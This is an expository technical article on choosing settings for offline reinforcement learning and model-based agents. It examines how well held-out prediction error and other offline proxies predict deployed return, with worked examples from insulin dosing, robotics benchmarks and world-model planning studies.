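# Tuning learned models and agents from offline data: how well predictive metrics stand in for deployed performance

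## Choosing settings when the system cannot be tried first

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions, with no trials in the environment where it will work. This suits fields such as intensive care and robotics, where a bad trial can injure someone or cost a lot of money. As with every learning method, a person must choose settings, such as the size of a neural network or the strength of a penalty on unfamiliar actions, and the results depend heavily on them. An engineer with an accurate simulator can try many settings and keep whichever performs best. Without one, the engineer must also use the record to choose the settings, by comparing them on a proxy for real performance that is computed from the record alone.

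### Insulin dosing as an example

A clinician on an intensive care ward measures the blood glucose of a patient on an insulin infusion, then raises the infusion rate, lowers it or leaves it alone. The hospital's records, or logged data, hold many thousands of such steps. Each consists of the patient's condition (the state), the rate the clinician chose (the action), a score for how things went (the reward) and the patient's condition at the next decision (the next state). A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the log, here a mixture of many clinicians' habits. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, trained insulin policies on simulated records of this kind, with a reward that combined an index of glucose risk with penalties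 for extreme lows and highs.

The return is the sum of rewards that a policy collects when it runs in the real environment. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, which gives the expected return

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

A reward 50 decisions ahead keeps about 60% of its weight with $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 0.5% with $\gamma = 0.90$. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal, and return estimates that use different factors cannot be compared directly.

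Coverage is the extent to which the logged data contain the states and actions that a new policy would visit. It depends on both the policy and the log. If clinicians on this ward never gave a large dose to a patient with mildly raised glucose, the records cover a cautious policy well but contain no evidence about a policy that gives such doses.

Some methods use the log to learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. In the example, it would forecast glucose an hour from now under a given infusion rate. Many authors call it a world model. A solver is the planning or policy-learning algorithm that turns a model or a dataset into actions. Model-based methods run the solver on the dynamics model. Model-free methods learn a policy, or an estimate of each action's value, directly from the log.

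Logged data are usually the only evidence available for clinical systems. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026. Three had tested their system in a prospective human trial and two in a simulator, while the other 45 relied on historical data alone. In one prominent case, the 2025 OVISS study, researchers trained a policy for when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in patients with septic shock. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, report that the design used 14 variables for the patient's state, a reward of −20 for death and +1 for a reduced dose of another drug, and a discount factor of 0.99. From the records of more than 14,000 patients, the OVISS team projected lower odds of death under the learned policy (odds ratio 0.81), but they did not use it to treat anyone. Murray and colleagues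 consider that benefit larger than earlier trials suggest.

### Four groups of settings

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2026) sorts the settings of a model-based system into three sets, each requiring a different kind of evidence. Settings that apply only once the trained system is acting form a fourth set.

**Model settings**, such as architecture, learning rate and training time, determine the dynamics model. **Inference settings** determine how the system approximates its uncertainty about that model. In principle, a Bayesian method keeps a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible dynamics model given the data. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for neural networks, so practitioners train an ensemble of models separately on the same data and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The typical inference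 setting is the number of models in the ensemble.

**Solver settings** govern the step from model to action. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a planner that proposes sequences of actions, simulates each with members of an ensemble, and refines the sequences that score well. Its planning horizon fixes how many steps ahead it simulates. A long horizon takes in delayed effects and also lets prediction errors accumulate. Another solver setting is the strength of pessimism. The method MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) subtracts from each predicted reward a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement:

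$$\hat r_{\text{pess}}(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \eta\,\sigma(s,a).$$

At $\eta = 0$ the solver treats the model's forecasts for an unprecedented insulin dose and a routine one as equally reliable. A large $\eta$ keeps the policy close to what the clinicians already did. The equivalent in model-free methods is the weight on imitating logged actions. Its plausible range can be wide, running from 0.0005 to 1 for ReBRAC, a strong method. In a model-free system, nearly every setting, including network width and learning rate, is a solver setting.

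The policy-learning algorithm can matter a great deal even when the dynamics model stays the same. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) kept MOPO's dynamics model and replaced its policy-learning algorithm with ReBRAC's. The hybrid did better than the other model-based methods on six of nine datasets.

**Run-time settings** take effect when the trained system acts. A policy that assigns probabilities to actions can sample from them or always take the most probable one, and the two choices can produce different returns from identical weights. The Decision Transformer, which treats control as sequence prediction, takes a target return as an input at run time. Jackson and colleagues point out that this target adds considerably to the tuning burden when nobody knows a suitable value. Run-time settings can be changed without retraining, but each value defines a different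 policy whose return is still difficult to judge offline.

Larger experiments have strengthened the evidence that these choices matter. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues tuned model training and planning automatically, guided by real returns, and outperformed settings chosen by human experts. One tuned agent ran so well that it caused a numerical overflow in the simulator. The best configurations differed from task to task. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. When they compared their tuned models with the published configurations on 49 shared datasets, tuning had reversed the ranking of two well-known model-free algorithms, putting implicit Q-learning (IQL) ahead of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ).

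### Why held-out data suffice for a classifier

Someone who builds an image classifier faces the same problem of choosing settings and has a simple answer to it. The developer sets aside some labelled images, trains each candidate on the rest, and counts the mistakes on the images set aside. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, trace the success of this practice to one inequality. For a fixed classifier $h$ and $n$ independent held-out examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

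$$|\widehat{\text{err}}(h) - \text{err}(h)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2n}\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}}.$$

With 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one. If the guarantee must hold for 100 classifiers compared on those images, the margin grows only to 2.0 points. Both margins assume that the held-out images resemble those the classifier will be used on later. That is reasonable, because labelling one photograph does not affect which photograph arrives next.

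A dosing policy cannot be validated in the usual way, because the log has no label for most of its decisions. If the policy would give four units and the clinician gave two, the log does not show what four units would have done. Tang and Wiens (2021), who studied treatment policies for sepsis in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason observed returns in a validation set cannot simply replace a trial. The equivalent of validation would be to run each candidate policy on patients.

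The policy also changes which states occur, because deployment is a closed loop in which the system's actions affect what it observes next. Suppose a glucose model errs by 5 mg/dL on average in ordinary states and by 50 mg/dL when glucose is very low, and very low readings make up 1% of the log. Its average held-out error is then about 5.5 mg/dL. A policy that doses harder than the clinicians did might put patients in the low range 20% of the time. The same model would then err by 14 mg/dL on average, and its errors would be largest when glucose is very low, where they are most dangerous. Collecting more held-out data from the same ward would only make the 5.5 mg/dL estimate more precise.

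One way to evaluate a new policy is to keep only the logged episodes in which the clinicians did what it would have done. The number of such episodes falls quickly as episodes get longer. If the behaviour policy picks between two actions at random, the chance that it matches a fixed policy for 20 decisions in a row is about one in a million. Estimators that work state by state use far more of the data, but they need assumptions about how value or dynamics vary across states.

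A held-out split also contains every distortion in the log. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had merged irregular clinical events into fixed time intervals. In real intensive care records, this merging reversed the apparent order of glucose reading and insulin adjustment in more than 70% of the pairs that fell within one interval. When the team trained policies on merged and unmerged data from 30 simulated patients, merging cut performance by up to 60%. They also estimated each policy's return from its own training data by fitted Q-evaluation, which learns the value of each state and action under one fixed policy. On merged data, those estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the returns the policies achieved. The estimates could not reveal the distortion because they were computed from the same merged data.

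Developers therefore rely on proxies that address part of the gap. Held-out error measures the dynamics model's prediction error on logged data kept out of training. Calibration measures how well stated uncertainty matches actual errors; for example, well-calibrated 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) directly estimates the quantity of interest, a policy's return, from data that a different policy collected. However, *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that OPE methods have either exponentially growing variance or hyperparameters that also need tuning.

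### Selecting a policy and searching for one

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) distinguish selection, which means picking the best from a given set of trained policies, from tuning, which also includes a strategy for deciding which configurations to train next. For selection, they train policies under many settings, compute a summary number for each from the log, and run the top $k$ in the real environment. They trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated control tasks, using three algorithms and varying the network size, learning rate and training length. Later studies still follow this workflow. *From Observation to Intervention*, an October 2026 paper on bus-holding control, applies it to policies that decide how long buses should wait at stops. Some of the paper's configurations learned almost nothing useful, although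 they were trained on the same records as the others.

Even a single training run requires choosing among policies, because stopping at different points produces different ones. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) notes that standard offline algorithms rarely validate on held-out data and usually run for a fixed number of updates.

A proxy must be more reliable to guide a search than to select among a few candidates. If all candidates have the same true return and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will exceed the true return by about 12 on average among five candidates and by about 25 among a hundred. A search that uses the proxy as its target makes this error worse, because it steers training towards configurations whose returns the proxy overestimates.

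The tasks also differ in how much compute they require. Selecting among hundreds of policies makes sense when there is enough compute to train them all and trials are the bottleneck. Omi and colleagues, whose experiment took nearly a million GPU-hours, doubt that these conditions hold for policies with billions of parameters. They aim to find default settings that transfer to new datasets, so that practitioners can train fewer candidates.

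### Scoring a proxy

Researchers need the true returns to check whether a proxy works, so they test it where trials are harmless. Paine and colleagues ran every policy for 100 episodes in simulation and used three scores to compare the results with the numbers computed offline.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two lists rank the same items. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks. Regret@k is the true return of the best configuration in the whole set minus the true return of the best among the $k$ that the proxy rates highest. Absolute error is the average distance between estimated and true return.

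Take five configurations of the insulin controller, with returns on an arbitrary scale.

| Configuration | Estimated return | True return | Rank by estimate | True rank | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 1 | 4 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| E | 50 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |

The squared rank differences are 9, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 12, so the rank correlation is $1 - 72/120 = 0.4$. A hospital that can deploy only one configuration takes A and gets 40 when the best available was 75, a regret@1 of 35. If it can try two, it tries A and B and finds that B achieves 75, so regret@2 is 0. The mean absolute error is 21.

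The average true return of the five configurations is 49, so picking one at random has an expected regret of 26, which is lower than the regret of the proxy's first choice. With two trials, the proxy does better than random choice, since the better of two different configurations drawn at random has an expected regret of 13. A proxy can therefore have a positive rank correlation with true return and still make a first choice that is worse than random, as happens here because it badly overrates one configuration and ranks it first.

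*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) gives a sharper example with ten policies. One ranking reverses the order of the best five and gets the other five right. Its rank correlation is 0.76, but its top choice is the fifth-best policy. Another ranking puts the best two first and reverses the other eight. Its correlation is −0.02, but its regret is zero from the first trial. For someone who will deploy one policy, regret at a small $k$ is the score that matters, because a high correlation may come entirely from sorting the bad candidates correctly.

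Absolute error matters for deciding whether to deploy any configuration at all. A proxy that overrated every configuration by exactly 30 would still pick the best one every time, but it could make that configuration look better than the clinicians when it is worse. The clinicians' own return is known from the logged rewards. If it were 65 in the example above, configuration A would look like a gain of 25 but turn out to be a loss of 25.

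### Online trials behind offline results

In much of the published work on offline reinforcement learning, developers tried the system before choosing its settings. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov pointed out in 2021 that papers commonly reported the best result over a set of hyperparameters, found by running every trained policy in the environment, and often did not state how many policies had been run. To measure the effect, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov used another group's released benchmark results to compute the expected best return if a practitioner could run only a few policies, drawn at random from those trained. The figures below are for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

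| Algorithm | 1 policy tried | 3 tried | 8 tried | All tried | Policies trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1794 | 2179 | – | 2179 | 3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 1773 | 2072 | 2391 | 2832 | 30 |
| BCQ | 1325 | 1742 | 1986 | 2062 | 12 |
| MOPO | 11 | 24 | 46 | 78 | 30 |

Behavioural cloning imitates the logged actions, while conservative Q-learning keeps its value estimates low for actions the log does not support. Imitation is ahead up to a budget of four trials, but conservative Q-learning is far ahead in the "all tried" column, which is the result a paper would normally report. That column partly reflects the length of each search, because the number of policies trained differs tenfold between the two methods. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave every algorithm the same search budget on finance, energy and industrial control tasks, and imitation was again competitive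 when trials were few.

Four years later Jackson and colleagues found the practice still widespread. They distinguish four settings that authors had all called offline:

- zero-shot, in which one policy goes from the log to deployment with no trials;
- selection among trained policies by trials before deployment;
- selection among them after deployment, from observed performance;
- fine-tuning of a single policy on new data.

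According to Jackson and colleagues, many papers implicitly use trials before deployment, with no limit on the number of evaluations and with budgets that vary from study to study. Some also change the hyperparameter ranges from task to task, which in effect proposes a new method for each task. Jackson and colleagues therefore define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for every hyperparameter.

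They then re-ran ten existing algorithms on nine datasets under this rule, training 20 policies per algorithm and simulating a practitioner who uses a limited number of real episodes to choose among eight of those policies. No algorithm did well on every dataset. ReBRAC ranked first for at least one episode limit on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. The three model-based methods, including MOPO, never ranked above sixth or beat behavioural cloning on any dataset outside simulated locomotion. Their original papers had evaluated them only on locomotion. In 2026, Fellows and colleagues still gave undocumented online interaction as the reason for building a tuning procedure that uses no online interaction.

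A method can use knowledge of the real environment even if it is never tried there. Jackson and colleagues note that earlier model-based methods took the rule for when an episode ends, such as when the robot falls over, from the target simulator's code. They kept that rule in their comparison to match the earlier work, but advised later researchers to drop it. A hospital that wanted similar results from its own records would have to learn the corresponding rule from them or write it by hand.

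## Held-out prediction error of a dynamics model

A model-based system learns its dynamics model before any solver runs, so the model's held-out error can be measured without a policy or a planner. This makes it the easiest proxy to compute for deployed performance. Engineers use it to choose architectures and learning rates, and to decide when to stop training.

### Measuring the error

One-step squared error is the average squared distance between the predicted and the recorded next state over $n$ held-out transitions:

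$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\hat s(s_i,a_i)-s'_i\right\|^2.$$

Held-out prediction error depends on the units of the predicted variables, so practitioners usually rescale each variable before computing it. Explained variance already includes this rescaling. It equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

Many dynamics models output a probability distribution over next states instead of a single guess. Their usual score is the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log \hat p(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i)$. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, each transition contributes, up to a constant,

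$$\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma.$$

Suppose three models all miss a glucose reading by 10 mg/dL, so each has a squared error of 100. Their Gaussian negative log-likelihoods, leaving out the constant term, are 2.8 for the model with $\sigma=10$, 3.9 for $\sigma=50$ and 13.2 for $\sigma=2$. Lower is better, so for an error of this size, stating too little uncertainty raises the score much more than stating too much.

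Multi-step rollout error tests the model the way a planner uses it. The tester starts the model at a logged state, applies the logged actions, feeds each prediction back in as the next input, and compares the final prediction with the state recorded $H$ steps later. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) trains the model on this error, using a weighted average of the squared errors at several horizons.

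Errors compound over a rollout because each prediction starts from an input that is already slightly wrong. Let $e_h$ be the gap between predicted and true state after $h$ steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest one-step error on the true states along the way. Let $L$ be the most by which the model can multiply the distance between two states when it applies the same action to both (its Lipschitz constant). Each step carries the old gap forward and adds a new error:

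$$e_{h+1}\le L\,e_h+\epsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_H\le\epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

If the one-step error is 1 mg/dL, the gap after a 20-step rollout can reach 8.8 mg/dL for $L=0.9$, 20 for $L=1$ and 57 for $L=1.1$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same growth rate and notes that an agent has more opportunity to exploit a flawed model's errors when it plans further ahead.

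The error in the predicted return can grow faster than the error in the state. At $L=1$ the state gaps are $\epsilon, 2\epsilon, 3\epsilon$ and so on, and their sum over the horizon grows with $H^2$. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives this quadratic bound for undiscounted returns and finds that errors in a separately learned reward model add up only linearly. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019), Asadi, Kim and colleagues tried to avoid compounding errors with a model that predicts the outcome of a whole action sequence in one call, so it never takes its own predictions as input.

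### From lower error to a better policy

The case for choosing the model with the lowest held-out error rests on four premises:

- Error on held-out logged transitions matches error on the transitions that the new policy will produce.
- Small one-step errors on those transitions mean that the model's estimate of a policy's return is close to the true return.
- If the estimates are close for every policy, the policy that looks best in the model is nearly the best in reality.
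- Of two models, the one with the lower average error is also the more accurate one wherever the choice of action affects the return.

A classic result, the simulation lemma, supports the step from one-step error to return. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration. It measures model error by total variation, the share of probability that one would have to move to turn the predicted distribution of next states into the true one. If this error averages $\epsilon$ over the states and actions that a policy visits, and rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then

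$$\left|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\right|\le\frac{\gamma R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\hat J$ is the return that the model predicts. The proof starts from an exact expression for the gap when the rewards are known:

$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left[\sum_{s'}\bigl(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)\hat V(s')\right].$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the discounted distribution of states and actions that the policy visits in the real environment, $P$ and $\hat P$ are the true and predicted transition probabilities, and $\hat V$ is the value of a state according to the model. No state has a value above $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so putting a fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability on the wrong next states changes the sum by at most $\epsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ gives the bound.

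With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the bound is 99 and the largest possible return is 100, so a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step comes with almost no guarantee. At $\gamma=0.9$, the same model has a bound of 0.9 when the largest possible return is 10, which is far more useful.

Part of the weakness lies in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the total probability at every step, so that after 200 steps it has misplaced 200%. Following the part of the two distributions that still overlaps, they show that the misplaced share after $t$ steps is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$, or 87% after 200 steps. For known rewards and an error of at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the corrected bound is

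$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}-\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)},$$

which is about 49.7 in the example. No smaller bound is possible, because some pairs of environment and model reach it exactly. Take a machine that earns 1 per step and never breaks, and a model in which it breaks for good with probability 1% per step. The true return is 100 and the model's estimate is 50.3.

The solver picks the policy with the highest return in the model. The model can overestimate that policy's return by the full value error and underestimate the best policy's return by the same amount, so the loss is at most twice the value error, or 99.5 out of 100 in the example. To guarantee a loss of no more than 5, the model would have to misplace less than about 0.026% of the probability per step. Most learned models do better than their worst case, but bounds this loose cannot show which of two imperfect models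 will produce the better policy.

### Error on the states the policy visits

In the simulation lemma, $\epsilon$ refers to the states that the new policy visits. Held-out error refers to the states that the behaviour policy visited, and the insulin example in the previous section showed how far the two can differ. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a version of the lemma that makes the difference explicit:

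$$\left|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\right|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_{M}}+2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right).$$

Both errors are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much one distribution differs from another. $\epsilon_M$ is the model's average divergence from the true dynamics over the behaviour policy's states and actions. $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest divergence in any state between the new policy's action distribution and the behaviour policy's.

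Held-out negative log-likelihood estimates $\epsilon_M$ plus a constant that is the same for every model, so it is the right quantity for ranking models by the first term. It does not measure the second term, which can be very large. If clinicians choose the higher of two doses half the time and the new policy chooses it 57% of the time, the divergence is about 0.01. With $\gamma=0.99$, the second term is then about 2,800 even if the model is perfect on the logged states, although the return cannot exceed 100. Wei and colleagues add that the behaviour policy is often unknown in offline work, and that staying close to it conflicts with the aim of improving on it.

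The solver makes this worse because it searches for actions with a high predicted return, and so favours actions whose return the model overestimates. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, note that a policy may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. They also note that a model with large errors can still yield a good policy if the policy never enters the states where those errors occur. A penalty on unfamiliar actions, like the one in MOPO, reduces the exploitation of model errors, but held-out error still does not measure that exploitation.

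### Average error and the moments of choice

Even if the log matched deployment exactly, average prediction error could still hide the errors that matter. Suppose the action has no effect on the return in 99% of transitions. The other 1% occur at a junction, where one action leads to a next state of 1 and earns the reward, and the other leads to 0 and earns nothing.

| Model | Squared error on ordinary transitions | Squared error at the junction | Average squared error | Action chosen at the junction |
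|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.0199 | wrong |
| B | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0396 | right |

Model A swaps the two outcomes at the junction, so its error there is exactly 1 for either action. A planner using Model A turns the wrong way every time, yet the model's average error is half that of Model B. Further training on the ordinary transitions could increase Model A's advantage in average error without changing the planner's decision.

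*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests a larger version of this situation. In its grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and half of the 12 state variables are distractors. The same planner was run with 55 models. The rank correlation between a model's total prediction error and the planner's success was −0.25, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. With two models whose total errors differed by 1%, the planner succeeded in 97% and 37% of episodes, because the first model's errors fell on the distractors and the second's mainly on the variables that the planner used. Error on only the variables that mattered for the decision predicted success much better.

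### Objective mismatch

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) gave the name "objective mismatch" to the problem of optimising one objective, here the likelihood of one-step predictions, in the hope of improving another, the return. To measure it, they collected 1,000 dynamics models for cart-pole, where a cart must balance a pole, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. All came from PETS, a method that plans with an ensemble of probabilistic networks. For each model, they recorded the mean reward over ten trials and the log-likelihood on three datasets. The expert data came from near-optimal control, the on-policy data came from the end of a successful PETS run, and the third dataset covered the whole space of states and actions, using an even grid for cart-pole and uniform sampling for half-cheetah.

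| Task | Test data | Transitions | Correlation of log-likelihood with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Expert | 2,400 | 0.59 |
| Cart-pole | On-policy | 3,780 | 0.34 |
| Cart-pole | Grid | 16,807 | −0.06 |
| Half-cheetah | Expert | 3,000 | 0.07 |
| Half-cheetah | On-policy | 90,900 | 0.46 |
| Half-cheetah | Uniformly sampled | 200,000 | 0.19 |

The datasets with the widest coverage were also the largest, but they gave weak correlations on both tasks. They overlapped little with the states in which PETS had trained and used its models. A test set is therefore more informative when it resembles the states the controller will encounter, and adding transitions from elsewhere can make it less so. The expert data for half-cheetah are an exception. Lambert and colleagues connect the split pattern of results there with a failure in early trials from which the robot could not recover.

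Their other experiments came closer to the decisions a developer has to make. In one, they trained cart-pole models on the grid data and tested the controller after every pass through the data. For the probabilistic models, the reward peaked well before the validation error reached its lowest point. The error was still slowly improving after 500 passes, when the reward had already declined, so stopping at the lowest error would have kept a worse controller. In another, they took a model with a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly.

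Lambert and colleagues also used the same models to show the effect of coverage. They trained on the standard cart-pole task, in which the cart should stay at the centre, and then gave the controller targets elsewhere. Performance fell as the target moved away from the centre, where nearly all the training data lay. They also raised the correlation between likelihood and reward, slightly for cart-pole and more visibly for half-cheetah, simply by computing the likelihood on stretches of whole trajectories instead of randomly shuffled transitions. They suggest that a single outlier can dominate the score of a shuffled batch.

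In 2023 Wei and colleagues surveyed 46 papers that proposed remedies, many of which train the model to get values right instead of states. They also report a counterargument from Bayesian theory that learning from one-step transitions loses nothing if the policy fully accounts for the remaining uncertainty about the dynamics. Fully accounting for it is generally intractable, so the mismatch persists in practice.

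### The Acrobot study

Lambert and colleagues compared many trained copies of one method's model, whereas Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021), in *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning*, compared different kinds of model under one planner. They asked which held-out scores predicted the control performance of each kind. They tested on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint between the links and a reward that increases as the lower link swings higher. The planner tried 100 random ten-step action sequences in the model and applied the first action of the best one.

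They scored the models on two held-out sets of 20,000 transitions. One set came from a random policy. The other came from running the planner with a crude linear model, which swung the pendulum into more varied positions. The control score came from a separate loop, in which they repeatedly retrained each kind of model on data its own planner had collected. It is the reward, scaled so that random actions score 0 and the same planner using the true dynamics scores 1. The table gives the results for five kinds of model on the version of Acrobot that uses raw angles. The last row is the rank correlation of each held-out score with the control score, calculated from the unrounded figures.

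| Model | Control score | One-step explained variance, random-policy data | One-step explained variance, linear-model data | Ten-step explained variance, linear-model data | Likelihood ratio, linear-model data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.215 | 0.976 | 0.683 | 0.040 | 3 |
| Neural network, fixed variance | 0.612 | 0.983 | 0.957 | 0.484 | 25 |
| Neural network, one Gaussian with varying variance | 0.730 | 0.978 | 0.568 | 0.129 | 120 |
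| Mixture of ten Gaussians, one variable at a time | 0.963 | 0.978 | 0.957 | 0.807 | 143 |
| Mixture of ten Gaussians, all variables at once | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.845 | 0.566 | 137 |
| Rank correlation with control score | – | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

On the random-policy data, all five models explained about 98% of the variance one step ahead, although their control scores ranged from 0.215 to 0.968. Kégl and colleagues concluded that these data are a poor basis for comparing models because they are too easy to predict. They singled out ten-step explained variance on the linear-model data as the best predictor of control performance. The likelihood ratio, which compares each model's likelihood with that of a simple Gaussian baseline, ranks the five models in an order that matches their control scores slightly better. But with so few models, a single swap of two adjacent models accounts for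 the difference between a rank correlation of 0.8 and one of 0.9.

The ability to predict two separate outcomes mattered most on this system. A raw angle jumps from $+\pi$ to $-\pi$ when a link passes the upright position. Near that point the next angle is close to one value or the other, but their average is 0, the angle of a link hanging straight down. A single Gaussian can widen to cover both values but cannot concentrate its predictions near each of them. The mixture models can do this, and they beat every other kind of model by more than 20 points out of 100. PETS, whose ensemble members are single Gaussians, reached only 0.715.

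Kégl and colleagues then replaced each angle with its sine and cosine, which removes the jump. Single Gaussians now did as well as mixtures. Models that used only their average prediction during planning scored as high as those that sampled from their distribution, or slightly higher. Training still affected the score. A network trained for likelihood with an input-dependent variance scored 0.987 when the planner used its average prediction, against 0.963 for a network trained on squared error. Kégl and colleagues suggest that the varying variance acts as a regulariser and so reduces the build-up of error over a rollout. They tested one simulated system with a ten-step planner and left open whether the findings hold elsewhere.

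### Later tests with latent world models

Many recent world models predict images indirectly. An encoder turns each image into a vector, called a latent state, and the model predicts the next vector. Prediction error is then a distance in coordinates the model has learned, so the proxy can fail in a new way. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report that when developers removed the training term that keeps the vectors spread out in LeWorldModel, a model of this kind, the vectors collapsed towards one another and the next one became easy to predict. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but planning success fell on every task. Latent errors from different encoders are therefore not comparable unless someone has checked that both encoders still distinguish between states of the environment.

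Planning distance also matters. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel on a task in which a point must move through two rooms joined by a door. The table gives one-step error relative to a baseline that predicts no movement, which scores 1.

| One-step error | Success, goals 25 steps away | Success, goals 100 steps away, 50 steps allowed | Success, goals 100 steps away, 150 steps allowed |
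|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For nearby goals, models with lower error had higher success. For distant goals, planning worked best by a wide margin with the least accurate model. With 50 steps allowed, planners using the two accurate models overshot and so finished farther from the goal on average than random actions did. The comparison covers only three models, with 50 episodes per cell and one training seed each, and the least accurate model also differed from the others in using one past frame instead of three. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), attributes the failure to the objective that the planner optimises rather than to prediction. If that is right, no measure of model error could have revealed the failure, because the planner would have optimised the wrong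 objective even with a better model.

### Where held-out error works as a filter

Held-out error is good for identifying models that have failed to learn the dynamics. On Acrobot, the linear model explained only 4% of the variance ten steps ahead on the harder data, and its control score was the lowest in the table. On the sine and cosine version, it again explained about 4%, and its controller did slightly worse than random actions. A developer could have discarded the model without a trial. A natural threshold for discarding a model is the error of a trivial predictor, such as one that assumes nothing moves.

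Held-out prediction error also exposes faults in the data pipeline. Singh's early code passed the model only one of the five actions taken between successive frames, and training loss stalled at about 0.30 within the first pass through the data. After Singh fixed this and three other errors caused by undocumented conventions, held-out loss was 36 times lower. A loss that stalls early is therefore worth investigating, whatever it implies about planning.

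The evidence supports finer comparisons between models only under narrower conditions. The models should predict the same variables in the same units, and the test data should resemble what the new policy will encounter, as the expert data did for cart-pole. Scores over whole trajectories, at the horizon the planner uses, are more informative than one-step scores on shuffled transitions. Even then, small differences should not decide the choice. A strict cut-off would have rejected Model B in the junction example and Singh's best long-distance planner, so it is sensible to use prediction error only to remove clear failures and to choose among the rest with another proxy.

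The held-out error itself also needs checking. Singh's networks contained batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs with running statistics stored during training. In evaluation mode those statistics lagged behind the weights, and one model's held-out loss was 4.60 when its loss in training mode was 0.015. The training script saved the version with the lowest validation loss, but in one run this rule only identified the point at which the stored statistics had caught up. Recomputing the statistics on 100 to 200 batches of training data, without changing the weights, reduced the held-out loss from 4.60 to 0.0086.

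## Which prediction errors change the chosen action

A planner uses a dynamics model to predict the outcome of each candidate plan, scores the predicted outcomes and executes the plan with the best score. A prediction error therefore affects what the planner does only if it changes which plan scores best, and held-out error does not distinguish these errors from the rest.

### Errors that cancel and errors that count

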